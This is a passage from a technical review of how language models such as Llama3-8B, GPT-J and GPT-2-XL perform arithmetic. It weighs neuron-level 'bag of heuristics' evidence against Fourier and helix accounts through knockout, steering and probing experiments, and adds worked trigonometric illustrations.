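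This experiment is better evidence for a combination of heuristics, because it removes several kinds of heuristic neurons at once and selects them only by their labels. But the control could be stricter. The neurons whose heuristics fit the problem have the highest matching scores, while the control neurons are drawn at random and may be weaker or less consistent. A stricter control would remove the highest-scoring neurons from heuristics that don't fit the problem, so that any remaining difference would have to come from the fit between rule and problem.

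Setting a neuron to zero could also disturb later layers in ways unrelated to the neuron's usual function, because zero is not always an "off" position. For example, Du and colleagues plotted a Llama3-8B neuron whose activation ranges from about −5 to 2. Naganna and colleagues used averages instead of zeros in their knockouts. Faithfulness still fell quickly when they removed the selected neurons and hardly changed when they removed random ones, so the choice of zero probably doesn't explain the result.

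Even with perfect controls, the experiment couldn't distinguish the bag-of-heuristics account from its rivals. Whatever method a model uses to subtract 68 from 226, some neurons must raise the logit of 158. If they also raise the logits of nearby numbers, they will match rules such as "result between 150 and 180", and removing them will cause errors. On the helix account, earlier MLPs compute the result and the last ones write it out, so the same knockout should also cause errors. The knockout is therefore strong evidence that the answer passes through the labelled neurons, but only weak evidence that they do the subtraction.

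### The same neurons during training

A model might first learn one method of arithmetic and later replace it with another. Nikankin and colleagues looked for such a change in Pythia-6.9B because its developers have published copies of the model saved throughout its training. They examined 13 of these checkpoints, from step 23,000 to the final step, 143,000. The earliest was the first at which they considered the model's arithmetic performance good.

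They first checked whether each heuristic neuron in the finished model already had the same label at earlier checkpoints. The share that did grew steadily. They then measured the circuit's faithfulness at each checkpoint twice, once with all the heuristic neurons present and once with only those that kept their label to the end of training. On average, the lasting neurons accounted for 79% of the heuristics' contribution. Training therefore also produces heuristics that later disappear, but they contribute less.

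Finally, the researchers repeated the knockout for individual problems at each checkpoint, using 50 correctly answered prompts per operation. They removed 5, 10 or 25 fitting neurons per layer and compared the effect with that of removing randomly chosen heuristic neurons. At every checkpoint, removing the fitting neurons lowered accuracy much more, and removing 25 per layer brought it close to zero. They therefore consider a separate, algorithmic mechanism unlikely.

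The conclusion holds for a mechanism that bypasses the heuristic neurons altogether, since such a mechanism should have kept some answers correct. But an algorithm that used the same neurons to output its answer would have failed just as a bag of heuristics would. The study also leaves out the first 23,000 steps, about a sixth of training, when an earlier mechanism could have appeared and then disappeared.

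Pythia-6.9B is also poor at arithmetic. At the end of training it solves only 30% of the additions, 27% of the multiplications and 4% of the subtractions in the test range. It gets 75% of the divisions right, but about half of those have the answer 0. Nikankin and colleagues use only prompts that the model answers correctly, so that the circuit contains only components that contribute to correct answers. This excludes few prompts for Llama3-8B, which solves 97% of additions and 96% of subtractions, but it excludes almost all of Pythia's subtraction prompts. The training study therefore describes how a weak model gets its occasional right answers. A model that had learned an algorithm would presumably do better, so the failure to find one in Pythia gives little information about stronger models.

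### Changing an answer on purpose

If a neuron promotes answers that end in 7, turning it up should produce answers that end in 7. Du and colleagues tested this kind of prediction, which knockouts can't test because they can only make a model fail. For example, Llama3-8B answers "120 + 16 =" with 136. They aimed to change the answer to 137 by suppressing the neurons that matter for results ending in 6 and activating those that matter for results ending in 7.

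To decide which neurons matter for which digit, they trained a linear classifier to predict each digit of the result from the activations of their 320 neurons. It was more than 90% accurate for the units, tens and hundreds. They used the classifier's weights to rank the neurons for every digit. To try to change a digit of the result, they zeroed the top 50 neurons for the old digit and set the top 50 for the new digit to their average activation over all problems whose results have that digit.

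This produced the intended units digit in 81.4% of cases and the intended tens digit in 68.1%. Changing the digit at random would produce the intended one only about one time in nine. For the hundreds digit, the success rate was 39.0% even with 100 neurons, and sums below 200 almost never changed as intended. For the units digit of subtractions, the success rate was 61.4% with 150 neurons. For the units digit of sums, it was lower in Llama3.2-3B (49.4%) and Llama3-70B (42.3%).

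Causing one particular error is much stronger evidence than causing failure in general. The method also uses the same activation values whatever the operands are. These values usually work, which supports a central part of the hypothesis, that the neurons push towards a class of answers in much the same way on different problems. In 213 of 388 cases where the model had got the units digit wrong, the researchers could use the method to correct it, although they had to supply the right digit.

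However, a group of neurons can evidently encode a digit even when most of them don't match a simple digit rule. Steering succeeded although the matching procedure had given a digit label to only 66 of the 320 neurons, and the classifier ranked them all without using those labels. This favours the view that many neurons jointly represent the result over the idea that each contributes its own rule.

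The success rate also depended on which digits were exchanged. Changing a final 0 to a 2 worked in 95.2% of cases, but changing it to a 4 worked in only 29.9%. In general, digits four or five steps apart were the hardest to exchange, while 9 and 0 behaved like adjacent digits. Independent rules for "ends in 2" and "ends in 4" would not lead us to expect this pattern. Du and colleagues suggest that it may be related to the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark described, but did not test this.

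*Modular Arithmetic* reports a related intervention with much larger groups of neurons. The researchers ran Llama 3 8B on one addition while copying in the activations of its units neurons from another. For example, when they copied these activations from 261 + 512, which is 773, into 347 + 231, which is 578, the model answered 573, with only the last digit changed. In 200 pairs of additions without carrying, the model switched to exactly the intended number 51% of the time for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The hundreds digit was the easiest to change here and the hardest for Du and colleagues. The two experiments differ in the number of neurons and in how they set the activations, so this contrast doesn't show that either is wrong, but it does show that success rates depend on the method.

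### From symbols to code and word problems

Nikankin and colleagues used only prompts like "226 - 68 =" in their experiments. If the neurons they found are a general mechanism for arithmetic, they should also be active when the same subtraction appears in a story or a line of Python. Naganna and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B. In each model, they searched for the most important neurons separately for each format, then looked for neurons that appeared in the results for all three formats.

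The lists had the greatest proportional overlap when they contained only the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, which suggests a common core plus neurons specific to one format. For addition in Llama-3-8B, 784 neurons appeared on all three lists, or about 49 in each of the 16 later layers. In those layers, keeping only the neurons shared by lists of 100 to 500 per layer restored nearly full faithfulness for addition and subtraction. Faithfulness for multiplication and division improved more gradually.

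Models often solve a problem in one format and fail in another. Llama-3-8B, for instance, solves 96.9% of the tested multiplications when they are written as code but 75.4% when they are written in symbols. For such problems, Naganna and colleagues copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. With lists of about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85% in multiplication. Copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

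They conclude that the formats share a circuit and that failures arise because its neurons are in the wrong state. The evidence for shared neurons is good, but the evidence for this explanation of the failures is weaker. By the later layers, a successful run already contains information about the correct answer, so copying that information into a failed run can correct the output whatever caused the failure, even if the model misunderstood the word problem or didn't pass the operands to the circuit.

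The experiments also leave the attention heads and the first 16 layers intact, so they can't show that the formats share all the computation from question to answer. Naganna and colleagues note that the attention paths Mamidanna and colleagues found for plain sums don't work for word problems and code. Different formats may therefore use different earlier computations and share only the final stage, in the later MLPs. The three models also belong to one family, and the researchers selected the shared neurons using only prompts that the models answered correctly.

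### From a neuron's importance to its rule

Showing that a neuron matters does not show what it computes. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), a survey of the field, notes that methods that identify neurons by their causal effect do not reveal what concepts those neurons have learned, so researchers need other methods to find them. A neuron can also track a concept without mattering much to the network. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a "sentiment neuron" whose removal had minimal impact on a network's ability to detect sentiment. It also describes an experiment in which Leavitt and Morcos discouraged neurons from specialising in one class of input during training. The networks did not need such specialisation, and in some cases it made them worse.

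Nikankin and colleagues partly avoid both mistakes because they first select neurons by their effect on the answer and then look for a pattern. A labelled neuron therefore has both an effect and a pattern, but that pattern may not explain the effect. For example, a neuron labelled "even" might influence the answer mainly when the result ends in 8, and removing it would still harm even results more than odd ones.

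A direct test would replace each neuron's activation with the value its label predicts. Neuron 12439, for example, would get one fixed high value for every subtraction with a result between 150 and 180 and one fixed low value for all others. If Llama3-8B still answered correctly with all its heuristic neurons simplified, the labels would capture what the neurons contribute. Nikankin and colleagues don't report such an experiment. Du and colleagues come closest. They set neurons to a single average value for each digit, but they changed at most a few hundred neurons at a time and left the rest of the network to supply the other digits.

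## How do the Fourier and helix accounts explain the same sums?

Nikankin and colleagues started with individual neurons and looked for the problems that make each one fire. The Fourier and helix accounts start with the vectors that represent numbers. In these vectors, a model stores a number partly as a set of angles, and the accounts explain addition as adding those angles.

For a chosen period *T*, the number *n* has the angle 2π*n*/*T*, which is *n*/*T* of a full turn. With a period of 10, adding 1 turns the angle by 36 degrees, so 8, 68 and 158 all have an angle of 288 degrees. The network can store this angle as two coordinates, cos(2π*n*/*T*) and sin(2π*n*/*T*), which together form a Fourier feature. A short period such as 10 gives neighbouring numbers clearly different angles but gives 68 and 158 the same one, while a long period can separate 68 from 158 but gives 68 and 69 almost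 the same angle.

Adding two numbers adds their angles. With a period of 10, for example, 7 has an angle of 252 degrees and 5 has an angle of 180 degrees. Together they make 432 degrees, or one full turn plus 72 degrees. That is the angle of 2, the last digit of 12.

### Adding angles in small networks

This method first turned up in small networks trained on modular addition, in which sums start again from zero at a fixed number, like the hours on a clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. It saw 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs during training, and after about 10,000 passes through them it also solved nearly all the others. The network represents each number by its angles at five frequencies *w* = 2π*k*/113, each with a different whole number *k*. It combines the angles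 of *a* and *b* according to two trigonometric identities:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

Each candidate answer *c* then gets a logit made up of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) terms, one for each frequency. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct answer. A single frequency would leave very little margin. With *k* = 1, the number next to the correct answer would score 0.998. With the network's five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and equal weights, the correct answer scores 5 and the number next to it scores about −2.

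Researchers now call this the Clock algorithm, and the evidence for it in this small network is strong. The five cosines explain 95% of the variance in the logits. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) similarly reports that five Fourier components of the MLP's activations were sufficient and necessary for modular addition in other small transformers. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes a version for modular multiplication that uses logarithms to turn products into sums.

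However, a network can store numbers on the same circles and combine them differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks to add modulo 59. The Clock has to multiply the coordinates of *a* by those of *b*, and attention can do this. In a network whose attention was fixed, the researchers found another method, which averages the two points on the circle. The relevant identity is

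(cos(*wa*) + cos(*wb*))/2 = cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) · cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2)

and the same holds with sines in place of cos(*wa*), cos(*wb*) and the last factor. The midpoint therefore lies on a line whose angle is half that of the sum, at a distance from the centre that depends on *a* − *b*. The network then in effect doubles the angle, using operations similar to taking an absolute value, which an MLP can do easily. The resulting logits have the form

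|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza algorithm because the midpoints lie in slice-shaped regions inside the circle. It fails for numbers directly opposite each other, such as 1 and 7 on a 12-hour clock, because their midpoint is the centre and has no direction. Several circles with different frequencies can compensate for this. The network solved 32.8% of problems with one circle and 91.4% with three. When the researchers isolated one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

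Finding numbers on a circle therefore doesn't show how a network adds them. Zhong and colleagues also found that changing a network's width or the strength of its attention could switch it from one algorithm to the other, and that some networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel. If one-layer networks differ this much, a large language model with the same circles could be using any of several algorithms.

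### Size and last digit in GPT-2-XL

Ordinary sums don't return to zero after reaching a fixed number, so a model that used only a period of 10 could determine that 15 + 93 ends in 8, but not whether the answer is 8, 108 or 208. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) studied how a language model finds the full answer. GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, was fine-tuned on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260. It then answered 99.74% of the test questions correctly.

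The researchers applied the logit lens to the output of each attention layer and each MLP. Some outputs favoured all the numbers close to 108, while others favoured numbers that share a remainder with it. The MLP in layer 33 promoted even numbers, and attention in layer 40 promoted numbers with the same remainder as 108 when divided by 5 or 10. The researchers then applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different periods, to the logits of the numbers from 0 to 520. Among the short waves, those with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out. For this question, the five strongest waves in the final logits added up to a pattern that peaked at 108.

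Long and short waves contribute different information. A wave with a period of 520 has one broad peak, so it shows roughly how large the answer is. A wave with a period of 10 peaks at every number with a particular last digit. To find out whether the model needs both, Zhou and colleagues removed either the long or the short waves from the outputs of different components. They set the cutoff between long and short at a period of just over 10.

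| Outputs filtered | Accuracy without long waves | Accuracy without short waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The errors are more informative than the loss of accuracy, since almost any damage would make a model less accurate. Without long waves in the MLPs, the model typically missed by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without short waves in the attention layers, it missed by less than 6. The account predicts these errors, because it uses long waves for size and short waves for the remainder. In a further test with only the wave of period 2, the model's answer was still correctly odd or even 99.59% of the time. With only the wave of period 520, more than 96% of its answers were wrong, but they clustered around the correct ones.

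Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer, while attention mainly determines the remainder. The MLPs must also carry some of the same information as attention, because removing short waves from both did much more harm than removing them from attention alone, even though removing them from the MLPs alone did little.

These experiments mostly concern how the model expresses its answer. They don't show how it gets from 15 and 93 to waves that peak at 108. Neurons for "even", "ends in 8" and "close to 100" would also produce short and long waves.

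Pre-training on ordinary text was important. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on the addition questions from scratch, it reached only 94.44% accuracy, its wrong answers were within 2 of the correct ones, and the short waves didn't stand out. GPT-2-small, with 124 million parameters, reached 53.95% from scratch. When they gave it the token embeddings of a pre-trained model (the vectors with which each token enters the network) and trained everything else from scratch, it reached 100% in all five runs. Pre-trained embeddings clearly contain something useful for addition, but they contain more than Fourier features, so this experiment doesn't show that the periodic part caused the improvement.

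Fine-tuning could also have created a mechanism that ordinary language models lack. The researchers therefore examined GPT-J and the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2 without fine-tuning, using four worked examples in each prompt. The same periods stood out in both, but the study reports no filtering experiments on either model.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark provided causal evidence from models not fine-tuned for addition, and they examined the operands as well as the answer. They used all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J solved 80.5% of them, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. Most of their detailed results are for GPT-J, whose MLPs are easier to analyse because they have no gates.

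After GPT-J's first layer, the vectors for numbers show clear periods of 2, 5 and 10. They also have a roughly linear component: the direction in which the vectors for 0 to 99 vary most follows the size of the number almost along a straight line. There is a sharp break at 100, which suggests that the model represents three-digit numbers differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the line and the periods in one formula for the vector of a number *a*:

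**h**(*a*) = **C** · [*a*, cos(2π*a*/2), sin(2π*a*/2), cos(2π*a*/5), sin(2π*a*/5), cos(2π*a*/10), sin(2π*a*/10), cos(2π*a*/100), sin(2π*a*/100)]

The brackets contain nine values that depend only on *a*. The matrix **C** has nine columns, each a direction in the residual stream, and is the same for every number. With one period, the numbers would lie on an ordinary helix, circling while moving steadily in one direction. With four periods, there are four circles and still one direction of steady movement, a shape Kantamneni and Tegmark call a generalised helix. For whole numbers, the sine with period 2 is always zero, so the period-2 terms only distinguish odd numbers from even ones.

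The choice of periods involved some judgement. Kantamneni and Tegmark included 100 both because its wave was strong and because people write numbers in base 10. The period-2 wave stood out when they analysed 360 numbers but not when they analysed 361. They describe the Fourier analysis as preliminary and rely on interventions to show that the model uses the helix.

To fit the formula, they first reduced the vectors to 100 dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the vectors vary most. They then used linear regression to find **C**. In a typical test, the model receives 41 + 35, and they replace the vector for 41 with the formula's vector for 27. If the formula captures the information about 27 that the model needs, the logit of 62 should rise. They averaged this rise over 100 pairs of prompts and compared the helix with several alternatives.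 The figures below are for the layer where each one worked best.

| Replacement for the operand's vector in GPT-J | Rise in the correct answer's logit |
|---|---|
| The model's own vector | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the linear term | 6.83 |
| First nine PCA components | 6.13 |
| Ninth-degree polynomial | 3.09 |

The helix preserved about 86% of the effect of the real vector. It still did better than PCA when fitted to 80% of the numbers and tested on the rest. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit anything. Removing the helix directions from the residual stream did about as much damage as removing the whole vector.

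The polynomial is a weak baseline. It has degree nine, so it can change direction at most eight times and can't fit the last digit, which cycles ten times between 0 and 99. PCA is a fairer comparison, although it selects the directions with the most variation, not those that matter most for addition. The small gap between the helix and the circles suggests that addition relies mainly on the Fourier features and little on the linear term. The helix did worse than PCA on three of five other tasks, so number vectors probably contain structure beyond the helix.

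### From two helices to one

On this account, GPT-J computes 27 + 35 by combining the helices of 27 and 35 into the helix of 62. Each part of the helix contributes something to the answer:

| Part of the helix | 27 | 35 | Combined | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 180° | 180° | 360°, the same as 0° | even |
| Period 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | remainder 2 after division by 5 |
| Period 10 | 252° | 180° | 432°, the same as 72° | last digit 2 |
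| Period 100 | 97.2° | 126° | 223.2° | last two digits 62 |
| Linear | 27 | 35 | 62 | size |

The 7 and the 5 take the period-10 angle past a full turn, but they also add 25.2 and 18 degrees to the period-100 angle, so the tens digit is correct without a separate step for carrying the 1. The period-100 angle starts again from zero at 100, so the model needs other information to distinguish 128 from 28.

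If the model's angles were exact, the period-100 angle alone would identify every sum below 100. But neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on that circle, compared with 36 degrees on the period-10 circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the shorter periods protect the answer against small errors. As a preliminary test, they fitted a straight line to GPT-J's number vectors and added numbers along it. The line explained 99.7% of the variation, but fewer than 20% of the sums below 100 were correct. GPT-J itself solves more than 80% of them.

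"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tests where GPT-J builds the helix of the sum by replacing the vector at the "=" position with different helix fits. At some layers, the nine-term helix of *a* + *b* alone did better than 27 PCA components. The paper then examines the model components that write to this position.

The researchers sorted the twenty most important attention heads by what they write. Eleven move the helices of *a* and *b* to the "=" position. Five, mostly in layers 24 to 26, take the helix of the sum from earlier MLPs and write it to the logits. The remaining four, in layers 15 to 18, do some of both. When the researchers restricted the output of the first two groups to the expected helices, the twenty heads kept almost 80% of their effect.

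MLPs influence the result more than attention heads do, and eleven of the 28 produce 95% of the MLPs' total effect. For each one, Kantamneni and Tegmark measured how much of its effect reaches the logits directly and how much passes through later layers. The outputs of MLPs 14 to 18 match the helix of *a* + *b* increasingly well with each layer, and most of their effect is indirect. From layer 19 on, the match gets worse and more of the effect is direct. The researchers conclude that the earlier MLPs build the helix of the sum and the later ones turn it into logits.

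This seems to conflict with the results for GPT-2-XL, where attention mainly determined the last digit. Differences between the models and prompts may fully explain the conflict. Another possible explanation comes from GPT-J, where late attention heads write the helix of the sum to the logits after MLPs have built it. If GPT-2-XL has similar heads, its attention layers could supply the last digit without computing it.

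### Waves in individual neurons

Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested whether the helix describes what individual neurons receive. GPT-J has too many neurons to patch one at a time, so they estimated each neuron's effect on the answer from gradients. When they kept only the 4,587 neurons with the largest effects, about 1% of the total, and set the others to their average values, the model still solved 80% of the prompts. Nikankin and colleagues had found that a similarly small share of neurons was enough.

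The preactivations of these neurons rise and fall periodically as *a*, *b* and *a* + *b* change, most often with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The researchers described each neuron's preactivation *N* with the formula

*N*(*a*, *b*) = Σₜ [ *c*ₜ · *t* + Σ_T *c*_{T,t} · cos(2π(*t* − *d*_{T,t})/*T*) ]

where *t* stands in turn for *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*, and *T* for the four periods. Each *c* sets the strength of a term, and each *d* sets where a wave peaks. The formula has 27 adjustable values per neuron, which have to account for its preactivations on 10,000 sums. When the researchers replaced the real preactivations of the selected neurons with the fitted ones, the model kept about 75% of the performance that it had with the real ones. The formula also tended to fit the most influential neurons best.

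The fits support the division between layers. Neurons in MLPs 14 to 18 depend mostly on waves in *a* and *b*, while those in MLPs 19 to 27 depend more on waves in *a* + *b*. The neurons with the largest direct effects typically raise and lower the logits of numbers in a periodic pattern, often with the same period as the strongest wave in their preactivation. But these patterns are too complicated for simple trigonometric functions to describe well.

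The neuron fits are only partly independent evidence for the helix. A preactivation in GPT-J is a dot product with the incoming vector, so it would automatically follow the formula if that vector consisted only of the helices of *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*. The 75% therefore indicates how much of what the neurons use is in the helices. The remaining 25% could come from other periods, from combinations of *a* and *b* that the formula leaves out, or from information that isn't periodic.

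### The step nobody has isolated

The formula includes waves in *a* + *b* but doesn't show how they arise. When attention brings the two operands to the "=" position, adding their vectors gives terms such as cos(*wa*) + cos(*wb*). The Clock needs products such as cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*), which only a nonlinear part of the network can provide. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that GPT-J uses the same trigonometric identities as the small networks, but say they couldn't isolate this computation.

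That is a serious gap, because the Clock and the Pizza differ in this step. In small networks, Zhong and colleagues told them apart by checking whether the correct answer's logit depends on *a* − *b*, as the Pizza formula predicts. Kantamneni and Tegmark don't report such a test for GPT-J.

A method that doesn't rotate anything could also produce the helix for 62 at the "=" position. GPT-J represents 62 with this helix when the number appears in a prompt, so any procedure that finds the answer and represents it in the same way, including a bag of heuristics, would give the same fit. The experiments are therefore good evidence that GPT-J represents the operands and the result on helices, but weaker evidence that it computes the result by adding angles.

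The helix account is also less successful for Llama3.1-8B. The helix fits the operands well in this model, but the helix for *a* + *b* fits less well at the "=" position than it does in GPT-J or Pythia. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that Llama's gated MLPs may favour other methods. They note that the neurons Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B respond differently from those in GPT-J, and they think Llama3.1-8B probably uses modified algorithms. These differences between the models limit direct comparison of the two accounts, because the most detailed evidence for heuristics comes from Llama 3 and the most detailed evidence for the helix comes from GPT-J, which gets about a fifth of these sums wrong.

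Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock could be one method in an ensemble. In a blog post about the paper, Kantamneni goes further and says language models probably use several coupled algorithms.

### When a periodic pattern is not a usable code

A more general objection is that peaks in a Fourier transform can't by themselves show that a model has a useful code for numbers. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes all four researchers from the GPT-2-XL study, reports peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every language model the team examined. The team found the same peaks in older word embeddings and in a list of how often each number occurs in a collection of texts, which involves no arithmetic.

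This is because a peak reflects averages. If the vectors of numbers ending in 7 differ on average from those of numbers ending in 8, the spectrum will have some strength at a period of 10 or its fractions. But the individual vectors may be so spread out that the groups overlap. Suppose we place each number from 0 to 999 on a line, at a position equal to its last digit plus *B* times the number of complete tens in it. If *B* is 0, then 7, 17 and 27 all land on 7, and a simple classifier can recover every last digit. If *B* is 20, they land on 7, 27 and 47, with numbers of every other ending in between. The strength at a period of 10 and its fractions is exactly the same in both cases, but with *B* at 20 no linear classifier can get more than 10.9% of the last digits right, where guessing gets 10%. Fu and colleagues prove in general that strength at these periods is necessary but not sufficient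 for a linear classifier to recover the remainder from the group averages.

Trained networks can also have Fourier peaks in their number embeddings without a linear classifier being able to recover remainders from them. Fu and colleagues trained several types of network on the same 10 billion tokens of text and tested how well such a classifier did, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. A transformer scored 96 for odd and even and 85 for the last digit. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger peak at period 10 but scored close to 0. When the researchers replaced each number in the training text with one drawn at random according to how often each number appeared overall, the transformer's peaks remained but its scores fell to chance.

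Fu and colleagues call it unreliable to infer modular structure from Fourier spectra, and they name Nanda and colleagues and their own GPT-2-XL study as examples. The criticism weakens some of the evidence, such as the periods that Zhou and colleagues found in GPT-J and Phi-2 without testing the effect of removing them. It applies much less to the main results, which come from interventions. Nanda and colleagues removed frequencies and destroyed the network's performance, Zhou and colleagues caused different errors by removing long and short waves, and Kantamneni and Tegmark restored answers with vectors built from the helix formula. A periodic pattern that the model couldn't use would not have these effects. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) adds that Fourier probes trained on addition can also steer a Llama model's answers on other, cyclic tasks. Fu and colleagues themselves report nearly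 perfect scores for periods 2, 5 and 10 in pre-trained models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters.

Their training experiments also help to explain where the code comes from. They trained transformers from scratch on sums in which every number was a single token, as in the experiments on GPT-J and Llama 3. The periods that emerged depended on the training method and the random starting point, and the classifiers stayed near chance. When the numbers had up to nine digits and were split into several tokens, the networks consistently developed a readable code with periods of 2, 5 and 10. A model can therefore learn single-token addition without developing this code. GPT-J presumably acquired the code from ordinary text, which is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' finding that GPT-2-XL lacked it when trained from scratch.

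Fu and colleagues could also read only some remainders from the embeddings of their text-trained transformer. They recovered remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, but the scores for 3, 7 and 9 were close to chance. Later layers, which these tests didn't cover, may compute other remainders. Still, the periods of the helix don't directly account for some heuristic neurons in Llama3-8B, such as the one that responds to multiples of 13.

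## Can a heuristic neuron be a reading of a periodic number code?

The neuron for multiples of 13 is hard to explain with a helix, but many other heuristic neurons are not. If a neuron takes its input from a helix, its preactivation is a sum of waves, and its nonlinear function can remove everything except the peaks. The neuron then fires only on a regular set of numbers, such as those that end in 8, so it appears to follow a simple rule. On this view, the rules in the bag of heuristics are partial readings of one number code. Nikankin and colleagues allow for this possibility, since they regard Fourier features as one part of the mechanism and say that some heuristics rely on them.

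Neither they nor Kantamneni and Tegmark work out the connection, so the calculations without a named source are original illustrations that apply the helix formula to invented neurons.

### From a wave to a rule

Suppose that the vector at the "=" position contains the helix of the result *s*. The neuron's key has some dot product with each direction of the helix, so the preactivation is a weighted sum of *s* and the cosines and sines. A cosine and a sine with the same period always combine into one shifted cosine, which gives

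*N*(*s*) = *c* · *s* + Σ_T *A*_T · cos(2π(*s* − *d*_T)/*T*)

Here *A*_T is the strength of the wave with period *T*, and *d*_T is where it peaks. This is the part of Kantamneni and Tegmark's neuron formula that depends on the result.

The simplest nonlinear function is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. With a cutoff *r*, the activation is max(0, *N*(*s*) − *r*), so the neuron fires only where *N*(*s*) exceeds *r*. Llama 3 uses a smoother function called SiLU, which would make the rule's boundaries less sharp.

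Suppose a neuron reads a single wave of strength 1. If the wave has a period of 10 and peaks at 8, its value is 1 at every number that ends in 8 and cos 36°, or about 0.81, at numbers that end in 7 or 9. A cutoff of 0.9 leaves only the numbers that end in 8. With a period of 2, the wave is 1 at even numbers and −1 at odd numbers, so almost any cutoff produces a parity rule. With a period of 100 and a peak at 165, the wave is cos 54°, or about 0.588, at 150 and 180. A cutoff just below that admits every number from 150 to 180, the range in the label of neuron 12439.

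| Rule | Period | Peak | Lowest value inside the rule | Highest value outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| even | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| remainder 4 after division by 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.31 |
| ends in 8 | 10 | 8 | 1 | 0.81 |
| between 5 and 25, modulo 50 | 50 | 15 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| tens digit 5 | 100 | 54.5 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 150 to 180 | 100 | 165 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

The fourth rule belongs to the Llama3-8B neuron mentioned earlier that fits none of the five heuristic types. Read as a response to a period-50 wave, it is one of the simplest rules a neuron could have, though it looks arbitrary as a list of conditions. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix doesn't include a period of 50, but *Arithmetic in the Wild* reports that linear probes could recover it from Llama-3.1-8B's vectors for sums.

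The difference between the last two columns shows how much error each rule can tolerate. A parity neuron can tolerate a lot, while a tens-digit neuron that reads only one wave can tolerate almost none. Reading several waves at once increases the tolerance. If waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 all peak at 8, their sum is 3 for a number that ends in 8 and at most 0.5 for any other number. This is one possible reason for a model to keep periods 2 and 5, even though the period-10 angle already identifies the last digit.

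The same method produces rules about two digits. Neuron 2919 in layer 31 of Llama3-8B has the label ".64" for additions, meaning results that end in 64. If waves with periods 10 and 100 both peak at 64, their sum is 2 for numbers that end in 64. The next highest sum is 1.81, for numbers that end in 63, 65, 54 or 74, so a cutoff of 1.9 selects only numbers that end in 64.

A heuristic neuron can read a periodic number code only if it can pick out one wave without the others. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the directions of the helix in GPT-J are mostly orthogonal, so this should usually be possible. They also fitted a period-100 circle to all the numbers below 100 except those ending in 3, and projected the missing numbers onto it. The missing numbers landed roughly where they should, with 93 between 89 and 95. A cutoff on such a circle would therefore give a rule that extends to numbers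 left out of the fit.

The translation also works in reverse. The rule "ends in 8", written as 1 for numbers that fit and 0 for all others, is exactly equal to

(1/10) · [1 + 2cos(2π(*s* − 8)/10) + 2cos(2π(*s* − 8)/5) + 2cos(6π(*s* − 8)/10) + 2cos(8π(*s* − 8)/10) + cos(π(*s* − 8))]

The periods in this sum are 10, 5, 10/3, 2.5 and 2. All but 10/3 are among the short periods that Zhou and colleagues saw in the logits of GPT-2-XL. Fourier peaks are not evidence against last-digit rules, because a network that used only perfect last-digit rules would still produce the peaks. Nor does finding neurons with last-digit rules count as evidence against waves, since a network that used only waves would still contain such neurons.

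### Ranges that should repeat

A wave with a period of 100 has the same value at 65, 165 and 265. The neuron that fires from 150 to 180 should therefore also fire from 50 to 80 and from 250 to 280, unless something else in its input prevents this. This prediction about range neurons can be tested, and it doesn't follow from the bag of heuristics alone.

The linear term of the helix can't remove both copies, because lowering the preactivation at 65 raises it at 265, and vice versa. The term can isolate the highest or lowest band in the range of possible results, but not one in the middle. A longer wave can isolate a middle band. For example, the neuron could also read a wave with a period of 520, the longest that the GPT-2-XL study used, with the same strength and also peaking at 165. The total would then be 2 at 165 and 1.57 at 150 and 180, but never more than about 1.37 in the neighbouring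 copies, so a cutoff of 1.55 would leave only the band around 165.

Llama 3's gated neurons could also respond to a range of results without reading a wave, because they multiply two readings of the incoming vector. If one reading is proportional to 180 − *s* and passes through the gate, and the other is proportional to *s* − 150, the product is clearly positive only between 150 and 180. Unlike a neuron that reads a wave, such a neuron would have strongly negative activations for results far below 150.

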